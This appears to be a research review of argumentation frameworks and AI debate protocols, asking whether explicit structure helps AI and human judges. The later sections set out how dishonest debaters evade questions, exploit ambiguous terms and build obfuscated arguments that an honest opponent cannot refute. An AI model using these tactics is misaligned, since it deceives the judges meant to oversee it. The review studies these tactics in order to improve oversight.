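Han and colleagues also tested factual questions, where the labels record the correct answer. The judge receives web passages, some of which contradict each other. In Qlt-Arg, their method for this task, the more credible of two contradictory passages attacks the other, and a program computes the grounded extension. DeepSeek then answers the question using all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of which passages are in the extension. Han and colleagues describe a similar design in ArgCheck, a 2026 system by Chen and colleagues, which ranks sources by priority and uses the grounded extension to tell a model which evidence to accept.

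One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. The headline described a burn, but according to the article below it, the man had torn his esophagus by vomiting. DeepSeek answered yes when given only the passages. A scoring model rated the article at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the article attacked the headline, and the grounded extension excluded the headline. Given this information, DeepSeek correctly answered no.

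The overall gains are smaller than this example might suggest. On CONFACT, a set of questions with conflicting sources, DeepSeek was right 78.2% of the time with ten passages and no framework, and 80.3% with Qlt-Arg. Its accuracy was 78.5% with only the credibility scores and 76.7% with only the list, which is worse than with neither. Perhaps DeepSeek couldn't make good use of the list without a reason for the exclusions.

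The list contained every passage, and so gave DeepSeek no information, for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. On DeepFact-Bench with five passages, Qlt-Arg lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 81.0%. When Han and colleagues used it only for questions where the extension excluded something, accuracy rose to 87.5%. This selective version was more accurate than DeepSeek with the passages alone in all six tests, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, but on CONFACT it was less accurate than using Qlt-Arg for every question.

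Quantitative frameworks did badly on the same questions. ArgRAG, a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues, records which passages support or attack the claim and each other, gives them all a starting score of 0.5, and uses a formula to reach a verdict. It was 3 to 16 points less accurate than DeepSeek given only the passages. Qnt-Arg also scored about ten points lower than Qlt-Arg on CONFACT, but three points higher at predicting who won debates. This may be because a single reliable source can settle a question of fact, so it makes sense to exclude what that source contradicts, whereas an audience's verdict depends on the combined effect of many considerations.

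### From arrows to rules

All these systems rely on a model to recognise attacks and supports, and even experts often disagree about them. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026), people with expertise in EU politics classified 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither. Two people classified each pair, and they agreed 76.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels in 74% of cases.

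ASPIC+ requires fine distinctions, such as whether an attack targets a premise, a conclusion or an inference. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, considered using it in a system that checks risk assessments written by AI agents. They chose a form of assumption-based argumentation with supports instead, because ASPIC+ would have made classification much harder, requiring either six categories or several models.

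LLM-ASPIC+ (Fang et al., 2025) does use the full framework. It extracts rules and the preferences between them, computes the grounded extension, and gives the result to a language model, which produces the final answer. It is hard to tell how much the formal computation contributes, because the model might have reached the same answer without the grounded extension.

Fang and colleagues tested LLM-ASPIC+ on *BoardgameQA* (2023), a set of questions about contradictory information. Language models did poorly on it at its release, even after training on similar questions. The task suits ASPIC+ because the text provides most of the rules and their priorities. AI debaters usually leave their rules unstated, and they would probably dispute any ranking of those rules that went against them.

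*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) gives a better idea of where such gains come from. Its language model translates a problem into answer set programming, the language that Lehtonen and colleagues used for their ASPIC+ solver, and a general-purpose solver finds the answer. If the solver reports a problem, the model revises its program and tries again. Accuracy was 52% higher on average than with a language model alone, a relative gain equivalent to a rise from 50% to 76%. The paper attributes most of this gain to the repeated corrections, so it depends on extra model calls as well as on the solver's feedback. The choice of logic also mattered. On problems with defaults and exceptions, the system did much better than methods based on logics that don't let new information overturn a conclusion.

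### Checking one step at a time

The most informative experiment on explicit premises is in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), though it doesn't use an argumentation framework. The researchers asked models to find mistakes in solutions to mathematics problems. Their approach builds on work by Ling and colleagues (2023), who had models check each deduction against its premises but required the model to write its solution in a special format that named them. Mukherjee and colleagues start with an ordinary solution and have a model identify the premises afterwards.

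Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A model first lists the premises of each step. It then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against the premises alone. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks any step that is correct in itself but relies on a faulty one. They call this an accumulation error. In the problem about the treasure chest, there are 140 rubies and twice as many emeralds. A solver who miscounts the rubies as 150 will double that number correctly but get the wrong number of emeralds, 300.

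In the baseline, the same model read the question and all earlier steps, then classified the new step in a single query. The table gives the results for solutions that reached a wrong answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

| Type of step | GPT-4o, all steps (%) | GPT-4o, premises (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, all steps (%) | Llama 3.1 70B, premises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
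| Contains a mistake | 48.2 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| Relies on an earlier mistake | 13.2 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 57.5 |

The largest improvement is on accumulation errors, which the program finds by following the links. The gain comes from this formal computation, which can succeed only if a model has already found the original mistake. The computation resembles the ASPIC+ rule that an attack on a subargument also attacks every argument that contains it.

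For steps that themselves contain a mistake, the gain is 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the narrower context, since irrelevant material is known to distract language models. But their method also makes more queries per step and asks about arithmetic and logic separately, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the narrower context. Part of the gain also reflects a lower threshold for reporting mistakes. Llama rejected 11% of correct steps when it saw only the premises, up from 3%. GPT-4o lost much less accuracy on correct steps.

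GPT-4o's accuracy on a mixture of right and wrong solutions rose by 4 to 11 points across all four sets of problems. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, got worse on a set of competition problems. It identified premises less reliably and wrongly rejected many correct steps. The labels are also imperfect, because another model, o1-preview, produced them. When the researchers checked 71 solutions by hand, they found problems with its error labels in five.

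Models found the premises easily in these problems. GPT-4o identified 94% of them on GSM8K, and giving it the correct premises did not make it better at finding errors there. In a debate, by contrast, both models and people struggle to identify which arguments attack which.

In mathematics, it is also safe to hide the other steps, because the premises of a correct step entail its conclusion. Most steps in a debate are defeasible. A judge who saw only A1's premise would probably approve the inference that the bridge is safe, because the premise doesn't mention the problem with sensor 3. A judge who checks each step against its own premises must therefore also look elsewhere for exceptions, which argument frameworks represent as attacks.

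### Comparing the two formats

GPT-4o's gain of up to 11 points in one experiment and Qnt-Arg's gain of 1.4 points in another don't show that explicit premises are better than graphs. Mukherjee and colleagues counted correctly classified steps, while Han and colleagues counted correctly predicted outcomes. Finding more faulty steps doesn't always lead to a better verdict, because a solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer, and a debater can lose one argument but deserve to win on another. The experiments also used different models, and the older ones in the mathematics experiment may have had more to gain from help.

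A direct test would give one judge the same arguments with and without an argument framework. The closest comparisons also changed something else. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same generated arguments with and without a graph, but added the Decider's estimate to the graph. Mukherjee and colleagues gave a model the same solutions with and without premise links, but also changed the number of queries.

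For the bridge debate, one version of the test would show the judge A1, B1 and A2 as short statements joined by arrows. The other would show the table of premises, inference steps and claims. Both would allow the same number of queries. The researchers would need to know whether the bridge was safe, write out the premises before the test begins, and check them against what the debaters said. Otherwise, mistakes in the table could make a judge do worse, and the researchers would wrongly blame the format.

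## Does explicit structure help people evaluate arguments?

When people see a graph of attacks next to the text, their ratings follow some formal principles more closely. A graph could affect someone judging the bridge debate in three ways. They might accept A1 because A2 answers B1, as Dung's semantics does. They might understand the debate better and be able to explain what each argument contributes. Or they might be right more often about whether the bridge is safe. Researchers in formal argumentation have mostly measured the first effect, which doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge can agree perfectly with a semantics and still be wrong about the bridge.

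### Does a reply undo an objection?

The car battery experiment comes from Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them six sets of three arguments. Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they saw the argument alone, 4.0 after an objection, and 5.2 after a reply to the objection. The reply restored about 63% of the lost confidence, whereas under the grounded semantics it would have restored the argument completely.

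The replies may have been too weak. Another 18 people rated the conclusions of the objections, which averaged 5.1 when the objection appeared alone and 4.1 when a reply followed. On this scale, 4 means "as false as true", so these people were still unsure about the objection after reading the reply. They could reasonably keep some doubt about the first argument too.

Prakken and de Winter suggested that an objection makes people think of further objections. Prakken later tested this with Bezou Vrakatseli and Janssen in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, which repeated the original experiment online. The 103 people who finished gave the first argument 5.61 on its own and 5.21 after the objection and reply. A second group saw all three arguments at once and gave a similar rating, 5.12. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, such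 as that nobody can change a car's battery when the garage is closed. This should have alerted them to possible objections from the start and lowered their first rating. Instead, both their ratings were higher than the first group's and the gap between the two remained, so the explanation looks doubtful.

His other explanation, that participants saw the attacks as mutual, has more support. In one set of arguments, the power is out, so Claire can't charge her phone. The objection is that the TV is playing, so the power isn't out, and the reply is that the TV is broken, so it isn't playing. A reader has two conflicting reports about the TV and no reason to prefer the second.

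Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed Rahwan's arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the attacks meant to be one-way as one-way, and most people took them to be mutual. Participants in the original experiment may therefore have reasoned as ASPIC+ recommends, but about a different framework from the one the experimenters drew.

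Polberg and Hunter asked participants to label the attacks and supports in two written dialogues. They also warn that a formal version of an argument may not match what people had in mind, and they argue that frameworks need degrees of belief as well as support. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues cite Polberg and Hunter's observation that giving someone new, correct information doesn't necessarily change their beliefs. A framework can record that A2 answers B1, but a judge who already distrusts the sensors may not be persuaded.

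Rahwan and colleagues conclude that an artificial agent trying to persuade people may do better not to raise an objection to its own argument, even if it has an answer. By contrast, GRASP's formula makes an argument stronger after its defender answers an objection. If human judges react as the study's participants did, an honest debater would lose some of the judge's confidence by admitting a weakness and then addressing it.

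### Which semantics predicts human verdicts?

For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments in which most people in their earlier tests had identified the intended attacks. They gave these arguments to 130 students in Luxembourg, who first drew the attacks and then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The students discussed their verdicts in small groups before giving a final answer individually. When one argument defended another against an objection, most students accepted both and rejected the objection. The exception was a set of news reports in which the defended argument was that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Only 40% accepted this argument and another 40% rejected it, perhaps because they found it implausible regardless of the other arguments.

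Different semantics give different results in more complicated cases. In one, an encyclopaedia states that amylase is an enzyme, and a later article denies this. Two laboratories then correct the article, but one concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other that it is an inactive one. The grounded semantics leaves everything undecided because the laboratories' arguments attack each other. Under the preferred semantics, every extension rejects the article's claim and accepts the encyclopaedia's, since either laboratory's argument is enough to defeat the article's.

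The students' verdicts on the encyclopaedia and the article matched the preferred semantics every time. In a similar set about calculation tools, they matched it 97.5% of the time. With news reports, 67.5% of verdicts matched the preferred semantics and 27.5% matched the grounded semantics.

Cramer and Guillaume also tested a semantics called CF2. Within each group of arguments that attack one another in a loop, CF2 selects a set of compatible arguments that is as large as possible, even if the set can't defend itself. Suppose the three inspectors who blame one another's instruments also each attack B1. The grounded and preferred semantics leave all five arguments undecided. CF2 can select any one of the inspectors, and in each case it rejects B1 and accepts A1. Among 25 students who judged a case with this shape, CF2 predicted 56% of the verdicts on the arguments corresponding to A1 and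 B1. The grounded and preferred semantics predicted 12%, and none of the three predicted the rest. Only one set of arguments had this shape, so the result is weak evidence for CF2.

*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes a second experiment with harder cases. Sixty-one students imagined looking for treasure on an island where some of the inhabitants lie. Each argument gave an islander's claim about where the treasure was and, in many cases, named other islanders that person called untrustworthy. The invented setting prevented students from relying on what they already knew. They saw both the text and a graph of the attacks, and again discussed their answers in groups. Across 12 frameworks with 60 arguments, CF2 predicted 75.5% of the final verdicts, the grounded semantics 75.0% and the preferred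 semantics 68.4%.

The grounded semantics' score is less impressive than it looks because the semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who ticked "undecided" for every argument would match it 80% of the time, more often than the students did. Cramer and Guillaume think that many students used a similar shortcut, choosing "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. After setting aside 12 students whose answers often broke rules that all the tested semantics share, they found that 22 of the other 49 never departed from the grounded semantics in a way that was consistent with their other answers. For the remaining 27, CF2 was the best predictor, at 79.8% compared with 73.1% for the grounded semantics.

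They suggest that the harder task led more students to use the shortcut, which would explain why the grounded semantics did so much better than in 2018. Cases in AI debate will also be hard, but the judge has to pick a winner. If people deal with complexity by declining to decide, we can't infer from the experiment what they would do when they have to choose.

A framework built around CF2 could have verdicts that resemble people's, but Cramer and Guillaume point out that CF2 violates closure in ASPIC+, so the accepted claims could leave out something that follows from them by a strict rule. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also question whether human verdicts should settle the choice of framework, since people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and nobody concludes that probability theory is wrong. They think experiments are better for showing whether people can follow a theory without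 too much difficulty. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found some encouraging evidence of this for structured frameworks. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, they presented formal arguments in plain English, and people's verdicts matched the theory in most cases.

### What happens when people see a graph

None of these experiments compared people who saw a graph with people who didn't. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) made this comparison with 98 master's students in Belgrade who had never studied argumentation. It randomly assigned 57 to see each set of arguments as text with a graph, and 41 to see only the text. Both groups first took a short tutorial that included graphs, then rated the strength of each argument on a four-point scale in 16 tasks.

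Anonymity, one of the principles tested, requires that an argument's strength depend only on its position in the graph and not on its content. In one task, two historians infer from a painter's letters that he had only one wife, but one says she was Serbian and the other says she was Polish. A man called Roger says the painter had several wives. In another task, two detectives conclude that Carla killed Charlotte, but one says she used a pistol and the other says she used a knife. Carla's son says she is innocent. In both graphs, two arguments attack each other and both attack a third. A student who rates the historians equally, and above Roger, should therefore rate the detectives equally, and above the son.

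The table gives the share of students who complied with anonymity in each of the five pairs of tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Text only (%) | Text and graph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 64.9 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 61.4 |

The differences in the last three pairs are much too large to be due to chance, but those in the first two could be. The graph also had a large effect within single tasks. In one, three arguments had equivalent positions in the graph, and 82.5% of students who saw the graph rated them equally, compared with 24.4% of those who saw only the text.

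It isn't clear that rating the two arguments equally is an improvement. Suppose one detective has fingerprints and the other has a hunch. A good judge would rate the first detective's argument higher, but this violates anonymity if both arguments have the same position in the graph. A graph that draws attention away from the content could raise compliance while making verdicts worse. The experiment couldn't test this because Carla's case was fictional and had no correct verdict.

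Sanayei and colleagues cite this experiment to justify comparing language models with QuAD, but their models saw no graph. The models are comparable to the students who saw only text. In each pair of tasks, fewer than half of those students complied with anonymity. A model that correlates weakly with QuAD may therefore be more like an unaided human reader than one that correlates strongly.

*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports a second study that only partly replicated these findings. Graphs again improved compliance with some of the original principles, but not with the new ones. Participants had trouble with one of the new principles, which concerns defending an attacked argument, and the paper suggests that their idea of defence may differ from the researchers'. This principle matters most in the bridge debate, because A1 is accepted only because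 A2 defends it.

The second study also found that people without a graph complied better if they did graphical tasks, especially drawing the graph themselves. This may partly explain why so many students in Cramer and Guillaume's 2018 study accepted the defended argument, since they had drawn the attacks before judging, though they had also discussed their answers with others. A human judge in an AI debate might get more from drawing the attacks than from looking at a finished graph, but drawing takes more work.

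Compliance is weak evidence about whether graphs help people understand a debate. *text vs graphs in argument analysis* (2021) looked at this more directly by having 20 participants analyse political debates with a text editor and a graph editor. It found trade-offs between the two rather than a clear advantage for graphs.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model shows why a premise counts in favour of a claim, which a graph of attacks doesn't. It divides an argument into six parts according to what each contributes.

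| Part | What it contributes | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the statement at issue | The bridge is safe. |
| Grounds | evidence for the claim | All sensor readings are below the limit. |
| Warrant | the rule that makes the evidence relevant | Readings below the limit mean that a bridge is safe. |
| Backing | support for the warrant | Bridges with such readings have passed load tests. |
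| Qualifier | the strength or scope of the claim | normally |
| Rebuttal | a condition under which the claim may fail | A sensor was out of calibration. |

The warrant and qualifier together correspond to the defeasible rule d1 in the ASPIC+ version, and the rebuttal corresponds to B1's premise. The backing has no counterpart there because we adopted d1 without giving a reason, though a judge who knows nothing about bridges would want one.

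Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built a system that represents arguments in this way and lets people and a language model work on the same graph. It operates as follows:

1. A model extracts claims, grounds and the other parts from a set of documents and links them to the passages they came from. This first graph stays fixed.
2. The user builds a second graph by copying parts from the first or writing new ones, and can mark any part as confirmed, questioned or rejected.
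3. The model can propose additions, such as a missing warrant or a rebuttal, but nothing enters the user's graph until the user accepts it.
4. The user can set a piece of evidence aside to see how much the claim depends on it. If a change makes one of the model's earlier summaries out of date, the system marks the summary as stale.

A rebuttal in GroundWork can target a claim, its grounds or its warrant, much as attacks in ASPIC+ can target a conclusion, a premise or an inference. But GroundWork relies on counts of supporting and opposing items and on a model's judgement, whereas ASPIC+ would compute an extension.

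Vink and colleagues illustrate the danger of such counts with a scenario about a redesigned cancer drug. A researcher enters the claim that adding the drug to an existing therapy helps patients, and GroundWork finds 16 items in favour and four against. Twelve of the 16 come from mouse studies. In a trial with patients, 27.7% responded to the combination and 36.0% to the existing therapy alone. The argument assumes that what works in mice will work in people, a warrant that none of the documents states. The researcher finds the problem by checking where each item came from and then questioning the warrant, but a less careful user could have relied on the count alone.

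### Four experts try GroundWork

The designers wrote that scenario themselves, so it shows only how someone could use the system well. They also held sessions of about an hour with a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist, all recruited through their professional networks. Each expert described how they normally work with documents, and the designers then guided them through GroundWork with an example set.

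In the sessions, the immunologist said that arguments in scientific papers basically follow Toulmin's model. The attorney usually starts from a claim and looks for evidence, while the data analyst starts with very little and gradually builds a picture, so a fixed order of steps would suit only one of them. All four experts also relied on information that arrows in a diagram don't contain. The attorney gives a Supreme Court ruling more weight than any number of lower court rulings, and the immunologist doesn't treat a paper as established evidence before peer review. In ASPIC+, a judge could use this information to choose preferences between arguments.

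The sessions can't show that GroundWork improves anyone's judgement, because the experts didn't complete a task that could be scored and GroundWork wasn't compared with reading the documents or using a chatbot. The sessions also didn't measure how accurately the model had extracted the arguments. Four people can identify problems that the designers overlooked, but they are too few to show how common those problems are. They were also recruited through the designers' contacts, so they may have been kinder than strangers would be.

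### Effort, training and misplaced trust

A graph takes effort to read, and people need to learn what the arrows mean. In the second study in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, a brief tutorial improved compliance with several principles, so the training may not need to be long. These experiments don't report reading times, but there are indirect signs that people struggle as the number of arguments grows. Rahwan and colleagues asked 47 people to rate how well they understood each problem from 1 to 7. The average fell from 4.6 for problems with three arguments to 4.0 for problems with four, two of which attacked each other. In the online replication, 26% of those who saw all the arguments at once dropped out, compared with 21% of those who saw them one by one. These problems had only three or four arguments, and an AI debate could have dozens.

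Having a model prepare the graph saves work, but people may learn less from it. The data analyst told Vink and colleagues that organising documents was also a way of understanding them, and worried about losing control by handing the process over. If drawing a graph helps people more than seeing one, a judge who receives a finished graph may miss much of the benefit.

People may also trust a neat diagram more than they should. Vink and colleagues warn that an explicit argument isn't necessarily a correct one. Vesic and colleagues designed each graph to match its text, so following the graph could not mislead their students about which arguments attacked which. If a model had left out an arrow or pointed one at the wrong argument, the students' willingness to follow the graph would be a weakness. Researchers could insert such mistakes and count how many people notice them, with and without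 the text beside the graph.

The executive in the GroundWork sessions described their approach to AI summaries as "trust but verify", which meant spot-checking them, especially on familiar subjects. The judge in an AI debate often knows little about the subject, which makes a diagram more welcome but may also make its mistakes harder to spot.

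## Does structure make AI debate protocols work better?

Free-text debate helps some judges and not others. Researchers have designed more structured protocols to fix its failures, with good theoretical reasons but few experimental results. In a test of one of these protocols, judges were right 12.9 percentage points more often on average than with debate, but the protocol also asked the two sides to cooperate.

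### What free-text debate achieves

Experiments on free-text debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for one answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the hidden text, and debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding useful evidence in the text rather than from better checking by the judge.

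*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports newer results from debates without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Judges without expertise in the subject chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

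The gain is less impressive than it looks because the judges in the debate condition began below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points on average. The study analysed 507 human decisions across five experiments, so each comparison rests on far fewer. It also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a judge might be asked what kind of flight crashed in 2000. Accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The study describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but its own statistical test gives no reason to think the rise was real.

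Groups of people did better than individuals. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people cast weighted votes. Language models gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, and no method of combining several models' verdicts significantly improved on their initial accuracy. When similar models deliberated, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more varied panels, they switched more often when they were wrong.

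Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic, which was free to agree, assessed whether it was correct. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the consultancy condition, the judge saw only the proposer's output. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

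| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. A simpler prompt halved the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points, so the gain also depends on the prompt's wording. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the criticism. Neither condition held in the other two. Five pairings are too few to tell whether both conditions are necessary, or whether more capable models simply make better use of debate.

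When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the opening statements, the judges did just as well. Argumentation frameworks are useful largely because they work out which objections have been answered. If replies make no difference, a framework has little to work out, and a single criticism takes less work than a full debate. But the rebuttals may have contained useful information that the judges failed to use, and a clearer format might have helped them use it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't test whether rebuttals help when debate is used to train models.

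### Why designers added structure

Researchers first added structure to debates because debaters were evasive. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people played the debaters, one defending the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other a wrong one. A typical puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-text debates didn't work reliably even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them.

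Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Judges then lost track of which objections had been answered. In theory, the honest debater could win by focusing on the flaw in the other side's argument, but in practice the dishonest debater could usually steer the discussion away from it.

The researchers responded with recursive debate, in which each round examines one part of the previous round's argument:

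1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each gives an argument made up of two to four supporting claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Each debater can object to any of the opponent's supporting claims, or to the way those claims fit together.
3. The opponent concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the opponent's argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
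5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

In the researchers' example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects to a supporting claim that there are five primes up to 10. The dishonest debater then defends that claim by saying that two primes lie between 5 and 10. The judge only has to notice that 7 is the sole prime in that range, and doesn't have to consider the numbers from 11 to 20.

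This example also shows how a debater can exploit an ambiguous word. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7. But 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5, so adding the two counts includes it twice and gives the wrong total for primes up to 10. The dishonest debater wants to include 5 when defending the count and exclude it when defending the addition.

Barnes and colleagues found that arguments in the physics debates often relied on ambiguous terms. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would imply a spill, but there is no increase. They had also considered formal styles of argument, and found that rigid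 formats in general brought out this kind of ambiguity without removing it.

Their solution was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater knows which part to challenge, and if they aren't, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. This is easy to arrange for AI systems, which can be copied, but human debaters had to imitate it by replaying earlier rounds or bringing in a teammate who hadn't seen the later ones.

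ASPIC+ would face the same difficulty. If the encoder uses one symbol for both meanings of "the iceberg's displacement", the argument is valid by the rules, but if the encoder uses two, the argument has an obvious gap. ASPIC+ doesn't determine which encoding is right, whereas in cross-examination the debater who wrote the argument has to decide.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but their tests were mostly internal, and they changed the rules, questions and judges as they went along. They give no comparison of accuracy with and without cross-examination.

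### Why one path might be enough

Recursive debate depends on the idea, described by Irving and colleagues, that one path chosen by strong opponents can stand in for an enormous tree of arguments. They formalize this by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program and assuming that the debaters play perfectly.

Without help, such a judge can only answer questions it can work out quickly. If one debater proposes an answer with a justification, the judge can also settle questions in NP, because it only has to check the justification. If an opponent can reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement that survives every possible reply?", which belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further statement moves the judge up one level. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything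 in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponential time.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first million numbers. She also has to say how many are in the first half, which implies a count for the second half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Bob always picks a half with a wrong count, this check exposes Alice's wrong total without the judge having to count the primes.

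Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since real judges aren't programs and real debaters can't play perfectly. The important assumption is that Bob knows which half is wrong. A debater with unlimited computing power can always find out, but a real one may know that a total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Suppose Debater A argues that a bridge is safe because each of its 100 components is sound. If each premise about a component is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others, the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The argument therefore probably contains a false premise, although no single premise looks wrong.

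Learning that an argument contains a mistake does little to help the judge find it. Suppose the argument has 100 premises, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. Learning that at least one is false raises the probability that any particular premise is false only to about 1.6%. If exactly one is false, the judge has to check 50 premises to have an even chance of finding it.

Checking the argument's logic doesn't help because the logic is valid. If the bridge is unsafe, at least one premise must be false, but the logic doesn't show which one. Debater B could assume that the bridge is unsafe and that 99 of the components are sound, and infer that the remaining component is defective. But B could do this for any of the 100 components, so the inference gives no reason to inspect one before another. ASPIC+ has the same difficulty with Bob's two conferences, because an opponent who knows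 only that something in an argument is false must still attack a particular part of it.

The usual ways of measuring an argument's strength can overstate the strength of arguments with many uncertain premises. Under the weakest-link ordering, an argument from 100 premises is no weaker than an argument from one premise of the same quality, so doubts never add up. If we enter the premises into DF-QuAD as 100 separate supporters with a strength of 0.99, they raise the claim's strength almost to 1. To give a result near 0.37 (0.99^100), a framework must represent the claim as depending on all 100 premises together and use probabilities or something similar.

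Real obfuscated arguments can be harder than this, because there may be no feasible way for either debater to check the parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false for some range, but to say which one, they would have to find a factor. The security of a widely used encryption system depends on nobody being able to do that quickly.

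Recursive debate favors the dishonest debater here. The honest debater must choose a range to challenge, will probably choose one without a factor, and then loses the round because the opponent's claim about that range is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments by Barnes, so the problem isn't confined to cryptography.

A judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras earlier proposed a protocol that avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out everything a judge would need to check their claims. The judge can then rely on the honest debater to find any flaw efficiently, but the protocol loses much of the benefit of examining only one path.

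### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no to a question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
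2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false. A fixed procedure then works out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
5. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. Bob's score is always the exact opposite of hers.
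6. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The rewards grow each round, so if Bob gives false probabilities early and is caught later, Alice gains more than she has lost by then.

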